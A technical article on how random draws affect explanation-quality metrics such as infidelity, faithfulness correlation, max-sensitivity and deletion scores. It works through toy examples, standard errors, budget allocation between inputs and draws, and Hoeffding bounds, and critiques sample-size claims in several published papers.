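# Random noise in explanation-quality metrics: convergence, sample sizes and the reproducibility of benchmark scores

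## Which explanation-quality scores depend on random draws?

An attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature, such as a pixel or a column in a loan application, a number for its influence on that output. Explanation methods produce attributions in different ways. Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradient along a straight path from a neutral reference input to the actual one. LIME perturbs the input many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. SHAP divides the output among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. These methods often disagree on the same model and input, so users need a way to tell which is better.

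Machine learning outputs are usually evaluated against a known correct answer, but attributions don't have one. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that a correct answer would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which would make the attribution largely unnecessary. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tried to create correct answers by generating images according to rules. This restricted them to very simple models, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones.

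So evaluators mostly work indirectly. They change the input, observe how the model's output or the explanation changes, and score how well the attribution fits. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with metrics that need no human judges, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Four widely used scores are infidelity, faithfulness correlation, max-sensitivity and the deletion score. All four can involve random draws, but what is drawn differs between them, and in some set-ups the evaluator can avoid random draws entirely.

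### The four scores

Here, $f(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$ (typically the probability of the predicted class), $d$ is the number of features, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity as

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\left[\left(I^\top \phi - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right].$$

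Here $I$ is a perturbation, a list of amounts to subtract from the features, drawn from a distribution $\mu$ that the evaluator chooses. The product $I^\top\phi$ is the drop in output that the attribution predicts, and the bracket after it is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better and zero is perfect. Yeh and colleagues list several options for $\mu$, including moving the input to a reference value with some Gaussian noise added, and blanking out a random square patch of an image. They estimated the average from 1,000 draws per input.

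Faithfulness correlation comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. Fix a subset size $n$ and a baseline value for each feature. Then

$$\mu_F = \underset{S:\,|S| = n}{\text{corr}}\left(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\; f(x) - f\big(x_{[x_S = \bar{x}_S]}\big)\right),$$

where the last term is the output after the features in $S$ take their baseline values. If removing a group of features with a large summed attribution tends to cost the model a lot of output, the correlation is close to 1. The score only asks for proportionality: doubling every attribution leaves it unchanged, whereas infidelity would normally move. The random part is the choice of subsets. Twelve features have 924 subsets of size six, and a computer can go through them all. A small image of 784 pixels already has 306,936 subsets of size two. Bhatt and colleagues therefore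 sample, and they concede that the resulting estimate may be inaccurate.

Max-sensitivity, again from Yeh and colleagues, concerns the stability of the explanation. Writing $\Phi(x)$ for the whole attribution at $x$,

$$\text{SENS}_{\text{MAX}} = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|.$$

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution that any input within radius $r$ can produce. The formula does not include the model's output, so a useless explanation that never changes gets a perfect score of zero, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge. They estimated the maximum by drawing 50 random points in the neighbourhood and keeping the largest change, which can underestimate the true maximum but never overestimate it. Bhatt and colleagues use the same name for a slightly different metric, which takes the maximum over actual data points within the radius that receive the same prediction.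 Those points form a finite list, so the score involves no random draws once the dataset is fixed.

The deletion score removes features in order of attributed importance and tracks the output. Its best-known version is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, defined as

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle,$$

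where $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ removals, $L$ is the number of removals, and the angle brackets average over the images in the dataset. A good ordering makes the output collapse early and so yields a large AOPC. Some evaluators report the output that remains instead of the output lost, in which case lower is better. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, do so.

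### Infidelity worked by hand

A toy model shows what the draws do. Let the model have three features and the output

$$f(x) = x_1(2x_2 + x_3),$$

so that the first feature acts as a switch on the other two. At the input $(1, 1, 1)$ the output is 3. Take the gradient as the explanation, which gives the attribution $(3, 2, 1)$. Each perturbation sets one or more features to zero, and $\mu$ gives equal probability to the seven possible choices.

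| Features set to zero | Predicted drop | Actual drop | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The attribution is wrong whenever the switch is turned off together with something else, because it counts the same loss twice. The squared errors add up to 14, so the infidelity is $14/7 = 2$.

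Suppose the evaluator can make only three draws. One run removes feature 2, then features 1 and 3, then features 2 and 3. The squared errors are 0, 1 and 0, and the reported infidelity is 0.33. A second run removes features 1 and 2, then feature 3, then all three, for errors of 4, 0 and 9 and an infidelity of 4.33. The scores differ by a factor of thirteen, although neither run contains a mistake and both use the same model, input and attribution. Four of the seven perturbations give an error of zero, so there is a $(4/7)^3$, or about 19%, chance that all three draws do and the attribution gets a perfect score. Real evaluations use many more draws, which narrows the spread at a rate that follows from statistical theory.

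### Target and estimate

In this example, the target is 2, the value the formula defines for the given model, input, attribution and distribution $\mu$. The numbers 0.33 and 4.33 are Monte Carlo estimates of the target, meaning they are computed from a finite number of random draws. A new seed (the number that starts the random generator) changes the perturbations drawn and therefore the estimate, but not the target.

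Changing the distribution of the draws changes the value that the score converges to. The toy attribution has an infidelity of exactly 0 if the evaluator removes features one at a time, and $5/3$ if it removes two at a time. Both values are correct, and more draws won't remove the difference, because they measure different properties of the attribution. Faithfulness correlation is even more sensitive to subset size. With single features, the predicted and actual drops match perfectly, so the correlation is 1. With pairs, the correlation is undefined because the actual drop is always 3.

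The target of max-sensitivity depends on the neighbourhood, so the radius and distance measure are part of its definition. If each feature of the toy input may move by up to 0.1, the gradient can change by at most 0.37 (in Euclidean length). With a limit of 0.2, it can change by at most 0.75. Within a fixed neighbourhood, the distribution from which the evaluator draws points affects how close the estimate gets to the maximum, but not the maximum itself.

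A new target and a new estimate are easy to confuse, since both change the number in a results table. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) separates them by first defining measures of faithfulness, then giving estimators for them with rates of convergence. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, draw a similar distinction in terms from measurement theory. They treat choosing which comparisons to make as specification, and approximating an agreed distribution as a matter of measurement error. They argue that published faithfulness metrics disagree mainly because of specification. If they are right, extra computing time will not make the metrics agree. They leave open where some choices belong, such as the reference value for a removed feature. When counting draws, it seems clear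 enough that the reference value is part of the target, since changing it changes the number that an infinitely long run would settle on.

Yeh and colleagues found that changing the perturbation distribution can change which explanation has the lowest infidelity. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they first perturbed the images with random square patches. SHAP had an infidelity of 1.20, while an explanation optimised for square patches had 0.46. When they switched to the perturbation distribution that underlies SHAP, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. The change of distribution caused this reversal, not random noise. Their theory predicts it, because each distribution has an optimal attribution and the Shapley value is optimal for the one that underlies SHAP.

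It also follows that some scores are random only to save computation. Shanklin and colleagues include a worked example with four features in which the perturbation removes one feature at a time. They average over all four removals, so the result doesn't depend on a seed. Square patches can also be listed in full. A 28-by-28 image contains 5,605 square patches with sides of one to ten pixels, the range that Yeh and colleagues used for MNIST. Evaluating all of them would take between five and six times as much computation as 1,000 draws and would leave no sampling noise. This isn't possible when the perturbation is Gaussian noise, because there is no finite list of perturbations to evaluate.

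Reusing one set of random draws makes a score repeatable, but the score is still an estimate. For example, Tomsett and colleagues computed a correlation-based faithfulness score on CIFAR-10, a dataset of images with 1,024 pixels each. Perturbing every pixel in every image would have taken too much computation, so they picked 100 pixel positions at random and used the same 100 for every image. Their score can be reproduced with those positions but would probably change with another 100.

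### When a deletion score is random

An evaluator can make the deletion score deterministic without extra computation, such as enumerating many perturbations or subsets. The attribution fixes the order in which features are removed, given a rule for ties. The evaluator still has to choose what replaces each removed feature, because a model generally cannot run on an input with missing features.

With a fixed replacement value, the calculation is deterministic. In the toy model, the evaluator replaces features 1, 2 and 3 in that order. If the replacement value is zero, the output falls from 3 to 0 at the first step and stays there. The drops are 0, 3, 3 and 3, so the AOPC is 2.25 on every run. If the evaluator instead draws each replacement value uniformly between 0 and 1, the AOPC depends on the draws. It is 1.93 when feature 1 receives 0.2 and the other two receive 0.5, but 0.79 when feature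 1 receives 0.9 and the others again receive 0.5. The average over all possible draws is 1.44. Switching from fixed to random replacement therefore changes the average score from 2.25 to 1.44 and adds noise around it.

Published evaluations use both deterministic and random replacements. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) fills removed pixels with zeros. Samek and colleagues replaced regions of nine by nine pixels with uniformly random values, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of the randomness. They accepted the randomness because they count a region as highly relevant if overwriting it in *arbitrary* ways lowers the prediction, and a single fixed colour would test only one way. Gevaert and colleagues compare three replacements: the dataset mean, uniform random values and a blurred copy of the surrounding pixels. The mean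 and the blur are deterministic, but they may leave information in place. For example, a pixel that was already close to the average hardly changes when the average replaces it.

Faithfulness correlation stays random even when the replacement is fixed, because the evaluator still draws the subsets at random. *VARSHAP* (2025) runs this score with either a "black" replacement, which is fixed, or a "uniform" one, which adds random values to the random subsets.

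### Where else the variation comes from

The metric's random draws are one of several reasons a score can change on a second run. The others arise earlier in the process, and revealing each one requires a different kind of repetition.

| Source of variation | What changes | Repetition that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The metric's draws | The perturbations, subsets, nearby points or replacement values | Score the same attributions again with a new seed |
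| The explanation method | LIME's perturbations, or the data rows and feature groups that SHAP samples | Recompute the attributions for the same inputs and model, then score them |
| The choice of inputs | Which N inputs go into the average | Repeat the evaluation on a fresh sample of inputs |
| Training of the model | The initial weights and the order of the training data | Train the model again, then explain and score it |

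Only the first row is run-to-run variation in the strict sense, meaning the spread of a score when only the evaluation's random draws change. A rerun with the same seed reveals none of the four sources of variation. Other kinds of explanation have further sources. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that a language model writes in plain words, and varies the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the language model that writes the explanation and the phrasing of the result.

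The first row is easy to overlook. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed several reliability checks from psychological testing but set aside test-retest reliability, on the grounds that their explanation methods and model were deterministic. That reasoning covers the second and fourth rows, but not the first. One of their two replacement schemes filled pixels with random colours, so the metric could have given a different score on a retest with the same model and attribution.

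The second row matters for LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP, but not for a plain gradient. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this noise using a random forest that predicts income from census data. Patel wanted to know how much the attribution for age changes when age is grouped into coarse bins, and first reran each method on unchanged inputs to find what the paper calls a "seed-noise floor". The effect of binning exceeded the floor in all six conditions for KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, but in only two for LIME on the raw attribution scale. In the other four, a researcher who had skipped the reruns could have mistaken LIME's own noise for an effect of binning.

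Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give an example in which rerunning SHAP changes the explanation of why a model denied a loan. In one run, the main factors are credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In a rerun with the same model and applicant, they are savings, checking account status and credit history. To separate the sources of disagreement, they use one seed for training the model and another for sampling the background rows with which SHAP fills in absent features. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the smaller datasets, and background sampling caused more on the larger ones. A quality score need not change by as much as the attributions do, because two attributions with different leading features can fit the model about equally well.

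Their work also gives two reasons for caution when reading such comparisons. The seed for SHAP's other random step, the choice of feature groups, had no effect in the setting they used for KernelSHAP, so the explainer seed controlled less than it might appear to. Replacing the random background rows with a few cluster averages, a popular remedy, makes reruns agree better, but it estimates the Shapley values of a compressed dataset, so a change in what is being estimated can again be mistaken for a reduction in noise.

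For max-sensitivity, the first two rows of the table overlap. Infidelity, faithfulness correlation and the deletion score can be computed from a stored attribution, but Gevaert and colleagues note that max-sensitivity requires running the explanation method again at every nearby point. If the method is random, its noise therefore enters the score. LIME gives two different attributions when run twice on the same input, so its estimated max-sensitivity would be above zero even with a radius of zero.

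The choice of inputs is a more familiar source of randomness. Yeh and colleagues averaged over 50 inputs, and Samek and colleagues over 5,040 images per dataset. Scores usually differ a lot between images, and Tomsett and colleagues remark that high variance across images may be acceptable because some images are harder to explain. A standard deviation over images is therefore a poor guide to how much the scores would change in a rerun on the same images.

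Retraining is the source of randomness that takes the most compute to examine. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports means and standard deviations over three training seeds for each of four model families, and calls the spread "run-to-run variance". The paper substituted another seed for one that produced a degenerate starting point in one of the families. The term "run-to-run variance" could be misread as noise in the metric, but the spread reflects differences between trained models. The perturbation curves add no randomness of their own because the replacement value is always zero.

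## How quickly does an averaged score settle as draws are added?

Infidelity is an average, and averages of independent draws settle at a known rate. Suppose each draw produces a value with variance $\sigma^2$ (for infidelity, the value is one squared error). The variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of K draws has variance $K\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by $K^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/K$. The standard error, meaning the standard deviation of the average over hypothetical repetitions, is therefore

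$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of draws halves the standard error, and gaining one more reliable decimal place takes 100 times as many draws. In the toy model above, the seven squared errors have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3.16. With three draws, the standard error is 1.83, almost as large as the infidelity of 2, so scores of 0.33 and 4.33 are unsurprising. The standard error falls to 0.91 with 12 draws and 0.10 with 1,000.

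The main advantage of sampling is that the number of features affects the error only through $\sigma$. An exact Shapley value requires a sum over feature subsets, and the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. Sampled Shapley values converge at the square-root rate. In *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) prove error bounds for a broad family of such attributions.

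In practice $\sigma$ is unknown, so evaluators substitute the standard deviation $s$ of their draws. This takes almost no extra computation. The software used in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) updates a running mean and variance as the draws come in, then reports a confidence interval based on $s/\sqrt{K}$.

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same formula to 50 repetitions of each simulated scenario. The score is a rank correlation that measures how well a method recovers feature importance. For Shapley importance, the median standard error was 0.026 and the largest was 0.10. For conditional importance, the median was only 0.003, but the largest was 0.13. The paper therefore notes that 50 repetitions do not resolve every small difference between methods. By the square-root law, reducing the largest standard error to 0.01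 would take about 8,000 repetitions.

Measured noise roughly follows the inverse-square-root law. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) reports the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of one of its metrics over repeated trials. This coefficient averaged between 0.4 and 0.6 with 10 samples and often fell below 0.1 near 100 samples. The law predicts 0.13 to 0.19 at 100 samples, so the decline was, if anything, somewhat steeper than expected. The noise also depended on the model. TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, needed at least 200 samples to reach about 0.05. The paper uses 100 samples partly because the mean score there is usually within 5% of the mean at 500. But that comparison is between averages over many trials, and a single run with 100 samples can be further off.

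The number of draws needed can also depend on the explanation method. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability score changed little with the number of runs for LIME and SHAP, but that an explainer producing random attributions needed more runs.

This applies to averages. Max-sensitivity takes the maximum over the draws and faithfulness correlation computes a correlation across them, so a small number of draws can bias these scores as well as make them noisy.

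### The relative error of infidelity

For infidelity, one can work out the error as a percentage of the score without knowing the scale of the model's output. Let $e$ be the prediction gap, the difference between the predicted and the actual drop for one perturbation. Suppose that $e$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $v$. The infidelity is the average of $e^2$, which is $v$. The fourth power of a Gaussian gap averages $3v^2$, so the variance of $e^2$ is $3v^2 - v^2 = 2v^2$. Dividing the standard error by the infidelity gives

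$$\frac{\sqrt{2v^2/K}}{v} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{K}}.$$

The relative error for one input does not depend on the scale $v$. It is about 45% with 10 draws, 20% with 50 and 5.6% with 640. It takes 800 draws to reach 5% and 20,000 to reach 1%. With 10 draws, the middle 95% of scores range from about a third of the true infidelity to about twice it.

The Gaussian assumption holds exactly if the perturbation is Gaussian noise centred on zero and the model is linear in the region the noise covers, because the gap is then a weighted sum of Gaussian variables. The documentation of beexai, a software package for evaluating explanations, describes centred Gaussian noise as a popular choice for infidelity, but it sets the noise's standard deviation to the average distance between pairs of points in the dataset. Few models are close to linear over such distances, so $\sqrt{2/K}$ is a rough guide there. If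 the gap is Gaussian but its mean isn't zero, the relative error is smaller than $\sqrt{2/K}$, because part of every squared error is constant.

In general, the relative error is $\sqrt{(\kappa - 1)/K}$, where $\kappa$ is the average of $e^4$ divided by the square of the average of $e^2$. A Gaussian gap has $\kappa = 3$. Heavier tails increase $\kappa$ and therefore the relative error.

| Distribution of the gap | $\kappa$ | Relative error, K = 10 | Relative error, K = 640 | Draws for 5% |
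|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 45% | 5.6% | 800 |
| Toy model | 3.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 1,000 |
| Laplace (double exponential) | 6 | 71% | 8.8% | 2,000 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | 89% | 11% | 3,200 |
| Zero in 99% of draws, constant in the rest | 100 | 315% | 39% | 39,600 |

The last row is an extreme version of what could easily happen with images. If the model relies on one small region, most random patches miss it and produce a gap near zero, while a few cover it and produce a large gap. With 10 draws, about 90% of runs would contain only zeros. Their reported infidelity would be 0, a perfect score, and their estimated standard error would also be 0, because $s$ is computed from the same draws. A small estimated error is weak evidence of precision when K is small and the important perturbations are rare.

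If the tails are even heavier (Student's t with four degrees of freedom or fewer), the squared gap has infinite variance and the square-root law fails. This can't happen when the attributions are finite, the model outputs probabilities and the perturbations are bounded, but $\kappa$ can still be very large.

### Averaging over inputs as well as draws

A published score normally averages over N inputs with K draws each. Write the value of draw $k$ on input $i$ as

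$$s_{ik} = M + b_i + w_{ik},$$

where $M$ is the average over the whole population of inputs, $b_i$ is the amount by which input $i$ differs from it, and $w_{ik}$ is the noise of the individual draw. Let $b_i$ have standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{between}}$ and $w_{ik}$ have standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{within}}$. The average contains N independent values of $b_i$ and, if every input gets its own draws, NK independent values of $w_{ik}$. Its variance is therefore

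$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{NK}.$$

With $\sigma_{\text{between}} = 0.1$, $\sigma_{\text{within}} = 0.3$, N = 100 inputs and K = 10 draws per input, the inputs contribute $0.01/100 = 0.0001$ to the variance of the averaged score and the draws contribute $0.09/1000 = 0.00009$, for a standard error of 0.0138. Raising K to 100 cuts the draws' contribution to 0.000009 but leaves the inputs' contribution unchanged, so ten times the computation reduces the standard error by only about a quarter, to 0.0104. With 100 inputs, the standard error cannot fall below 0.01, however many draws are added.

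An evaluator estimating how much the score would change in a rerun on the same 100 inputs should count only the noise of the draws, since the $b_i$ stay the same. To generalize to other inputs, the evaluator also has to count the variation in $b_i$ from one input to another.

| Inputs N | Draws per input K | Total draws | Standard error, same inputs | Standard error, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
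| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0095 | 0.0138 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0104 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0044 |

The lower two rows are equally reproducible, but the bottom one is more than twice as precise about new inputs.

The same distinction has become prominent in the evaluation of language models, where the question corresponds to the input and the sampled answer to the draw. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. Wang thinks prediction noise alone is the right measure only if people care about those specific questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public. In Wang's example, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Even if both models are deterministic and would repeat their scores exactly, a different set of 100 questions would typically shift such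 a score by about five. A benchmark of explanations can likewise be perfectly reproducible on its own inputs and still be uninformative about how methods would score on others.

Wang also finds that when two language models answer the same questions, prediction noise usually exceeds data noise, which makes averaging more answers per question worthwhile. This may not hold for explanation metrics, where the ratio of $\sigma_{\text{within}}$ to $\sigma_{\text{between}}$ depends on the metric, the perturbation and the dataset.

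A common mistake is to pool all NK values and divide their standard deviation by $\sqrt{NK}$. The pooled values aren't independent, because all the draws on one input share the same $b_i$. In the example with N = 100 and K = 100, pooling gives a standard error of 0.0032, less than a third of the correct 0.0104 for new inputs. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of explanations for network intrusion detectors, avoids the mistake by averaging each stability score over all perturbations of an observation, then resampling the observations 10,000 times for a confidence interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) measured the effect on two popular language-model tests whose questions come in related groups. Allowing for the groups made the standard errors up to slightly more than three times as large.

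The correct standard error is the standard deviation of the N per-input averages, each taken over K draws, divided by $\sqrt{N}$. It already includes both sources of noise, so they don't need to be estimated separately. A confidence interval of plus or minus two standard errors requires a reasonably large N. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals below a few hundred data points. This warning would apply to Yeh and colleagues' infidelity scores, which average over 50 inputs, however many perturbations each input received.

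### Splitting a budget between inputs and draws

For a fixed total number of draws, a score meant to apply to new inputs is most precise with one draw on each of as many inputs as possible. With the figures above, 10,000 inputs with one draw each give a standard error of 0.0032, compared with 0.0104 for 100 inputs with 100 draws each. Using one draw per input would be the best choice if extra inputs took no extra work, but the evaluator must at least compute an attribution for each input before scoring it.

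Let each input cost $c_{\text{input}}$ and each draw $c_{\text{draw}}$, so that the total is $N(c_{\text{input}} + Kc_{\text{draw}})$. For a fixed budget, minimising the variance amounts to minimising the product

$$\left(\sigma_{\text{between}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{K}\right)\left(c_{\text{input}} + Kc_{\text{draw}}\right).$$

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on K. One is $\sigma_{\text{between}}^2 c_{\text{draw}} K$, which grows with K, and the other is $\sigma_{\text{within}}^2 c_{\text{input}}/K$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

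$$K^* = \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}}{\sigma_{\text{between}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{input}}}{c_{\text{draw}}}}.$$

*The Implementation Lottery* (2026), which studies how to test automated research ideas, uses the same rule and traces it to Cochran's 1977 work on sampling. In the running example the noise ratio is 3, so the best K is 30 if an attribution takes as much compute as 100 draws, and 3 if it takes as much as one draw, as might be roughly true of a plain gradient.

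The exact value of K isn't critical. At a cost ratio of 100, using 10 draws instead of 30 raises the standard error by 11% for the same budget, and using 100 raises it by 14%. Using 1,000 makes it more than two and a half times as large. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports a similarly flat optimum for tests in which language models write code. Its estimate of the best number of runs per problem is 0.53 times the square root of the cost ratio, so a second run is only worth considering if a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs. With five runs per problem, misjudging the cost of a problem by a factor of ten widened the confidence interval by 1.3% or 9%, depending on the direction of the error. A small pilot that gives rough estimates of the two standard deviations should therefore be enough to choose K.

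None of this applies if the evaluator only cares about a fixed test set, because N is already set and the whole remaining budget can go into draws.

### Hoeffding's inequality

A standard error relies on an estimate of $\sigma$, which can fail badly when rare draws matter. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the problem by using only the range of the values. If $n$ independent values all lie between $a$ and $b$, then the probability that their average misses its expected value by $t$ or more satisfies

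$$P\left(|\text{average} - \text{expected value}| \ge t\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{(b-a)^2}\right).$$

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any $n$, even if the values follow different distributions, but its margin is wider because it has to allow for the noisiest distribution that fits in the range. In the toy model, where squared errors lie between 0 and 9, it puts the average of 1,000 draws within 0.39 of the truth with 95% confidence. The standard error gives a margin of 0.20, about half as large. If the perturbation is Gaussian noise, the squared error generally has no upper limit, so the inequality can't be used.

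Hoeffding's inequality is loosest when the values hardly vary. *Signed Evidence Flow* (2026) discusses a stability score equal to the share of perturbations that leave the sign of a feature's contribution unchanged. Suppose the true share is 98%. With 500 perturbations, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.06, but the standard error implies a margin of only 0.012. The paper offers a tighter bound that uses the variance, but notes that the true variance is unknown, so users have to replace it with a safe upper estimate. It also states that the perturbations must be independent of one another once the model and input are fixed, which is the condition that matters most in what follows.

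### One thousand inputs and fifty draws

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) make one of the more careful attempts to justify a number of draws. They study models whose output stays the same under certain transformations. One classifies three-dimensional objects from the ModelNet40 dataset, each represented by a cloud of 1,000 points, and its output does not depend on the order in which the points are listed. A faithful attribution should therefore give each point the same value after the points are shuffled. The score for one shuffle is the cosine similarity between the attribution of the shuffled cloud and the shuffled version of the original attribution, so a perfect match scores 1. There are far too many possible shuffles to average over all of them, so they estimate the average from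 50 random draws.

Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so $b - a = 2$ and Hoeffding's bound becomes $2\exp(-nt^2/2)$. Crabbé and van der Schaar set $n$ to 50,000, the number of inputs times the number of draws. For an error of $t = 0.02$, the exponent is −10 and the bound is 0.00009. They conclude that the probability of an error above 2% is less than $10^{-4}$ and that all the scores in the paper are precise.

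The arithmetic is right for 1,000 inputs. But the other dataset for which they sample, a collection of molecules called Mutagenicity, has only 433 test inputs. The same formula then gives 0.026, about 290 times as high. (For their remaining datasets they compute the scores exactly, so there is no sampling error.)

The value of $n$ is a more serious problem. The bound requires 50,000 independent values, and whether there are that many depends on how the shuffles were drawn and what the score is supposed to describe.

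| Shuffles | Claim about | Independent values | Bound on P(error ≥ 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 new ones for each input | These 1,000 inputs | 50,000 | 0.00009 |
| 50 new ones for each input | New inputs | 1,000 | 1.64 |
| The same 50 for all inputs | These 1,000 inputs | 50 | 1.98 |

A bound above 1 is uninformative, since no probability exceeds 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar define their target as an average over the test set, so the middle row shows a limit on what the guarantee covers, not an error on their part. The bottom row is more worrying, because their formula for the estimate gives each shuffle $G_m$ an index for the draw but none for the input, and the text introduces the formula by sampling one list of 50 shuffles. Taken literally, this means every input gets the same 50 shuffles. Averaging over the inputs then produces one value per shuffle, and only these 50 values are independent,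 so the bound only guarantees an error within 0.38 at 95% confidence.

The notation may be less precise than the code. The molecules in Mutagenicity have different numbers of atoms, so one shuffle cannot apply unchanged to all of them, and the sampling there must differ from the literal formula in some way. The point clouds all have 1,000 points and could share shuffles. They would if the released code draws the shuffles outside its loop over inputs, but the formula alone doesn't show whether it does.

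Even if the shuffles are shared, the scores may be accurate. Hoeffding's inequality only fails to guarantee it. The actual error depends on whether a given draw pushes the scores of different inputs in the same direction. Let $\sigma_{\text{shared}}$ be the standard deviation of the part of a draw's effect that is common to all inputs, and $\sigma_{\text{own}}$ the standard deviation of the rest. For a fixed test set, the variance of the average is then

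$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{NK}.$$

Adding inputs reduces only the noise specific to each input. With $\sigma_{\text{shared}} = 0.05$, $\sigma_{\text{own}} = 0.3$, N = 1,000 and K = 50, the shared noise contributes a standard error of 0.0071 and the input-specific noise contributes 0.0013. The shared noise accounts for nearly all of the error, even though its standard deviation is only one sixth as large.

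The common effect is probably small for random shuffles of a point cloud, because the points have no meaningful order and there is little reason for a particular shuffle to be bad for every object. The effect could be much larger for pixels. Photographs tend to have their subject near the centre, so if Tomsett and colleagues' 100 shared pixel positions happened to include few central pixels, most images would be affected in a similar way, and adding more images would not correct the problem.

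Language-model tests have an equivalent problem with prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways to allocate a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The usual strategy uses one prompt wording for every question. Its error falls as it adds questions but stops falling once the questions run out, whereas a strategy that then varies the wording can keep improving. A perturbation shared by all inputs is like the single prompt wording.

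Crabbé and van der Schaar also check convergence empirically. They leave out scores close to 1, because an average can only be near its maximum if nearly all the draws are. This leaves one explanation method on the molecules and five on the point clouds. They plot each score against the number of draws, with 95% confidence intervals, and report that all converge by 50 draws, which they attribute to the large test sets.

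The plots are better evidence than the bound. If shared shuffles had large common effects, the curves should swing noticeably over the first few draws. But a running average always flattens, because the fiftieth draw can move it by only a fiftieth of the gap between that draw and the current average. A curve can look settled while it is still some way from its target. Confidence intervals that treat all 50,000 values as independent would have the same weakness as the bound. A few complete reruns with new seeds would test the claim directly, since the spread of their results includes any effect of sharing.

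### A sample-size theorem for the Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, apply Hoeffding's inequality to one input at a time, so they don't need to consider whether inputs share draws. Their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) measures how much an attribution changes under small, harmless changes such as slight noise in the input, an added redundant feature or a retrained model. The drift, $\Delta$, is the expected distance between the original and the changed attribution, and the index is $1/(1 + \Delta)$, so a perfectly stable explanation scores 1.

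The theorem assumes that the $n$ draws are independent and identically distributed, and that every distance lies between 0 and 1. The estimate then misses its target by $\eta$ or more with probability at most $2\exp(-2n\eta^2)$. To keep this probability below $\delta$, it suffices to take

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\eta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

To estimate the score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the formula requires 738 draws. Sengupta and colleagues' table of sample sizes gives about 600, and its other entries are too low by a similar proportion. The table's entries match a formula with $\ln(1/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(2/\delta)$, which bounds the error in only one direction. The worked example in the same appendix, a score of 0.82 ± 0.06 from 500 draws, is consistent with the theorem.

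The proof also defines the index as $1 - \Delta$, whereas the main text uses $1/(1 + \Delta)$. The accuracy guarantee still holds, because $1/(1 + \Delta)$ never changes by more than the drift $\Delta$ does, so an error bound for the drift also applies to the index. However, the two definitions give different scores, so a drift of 0.5 scores 0.50 under the proof's definition and 0.67 under the main text's.

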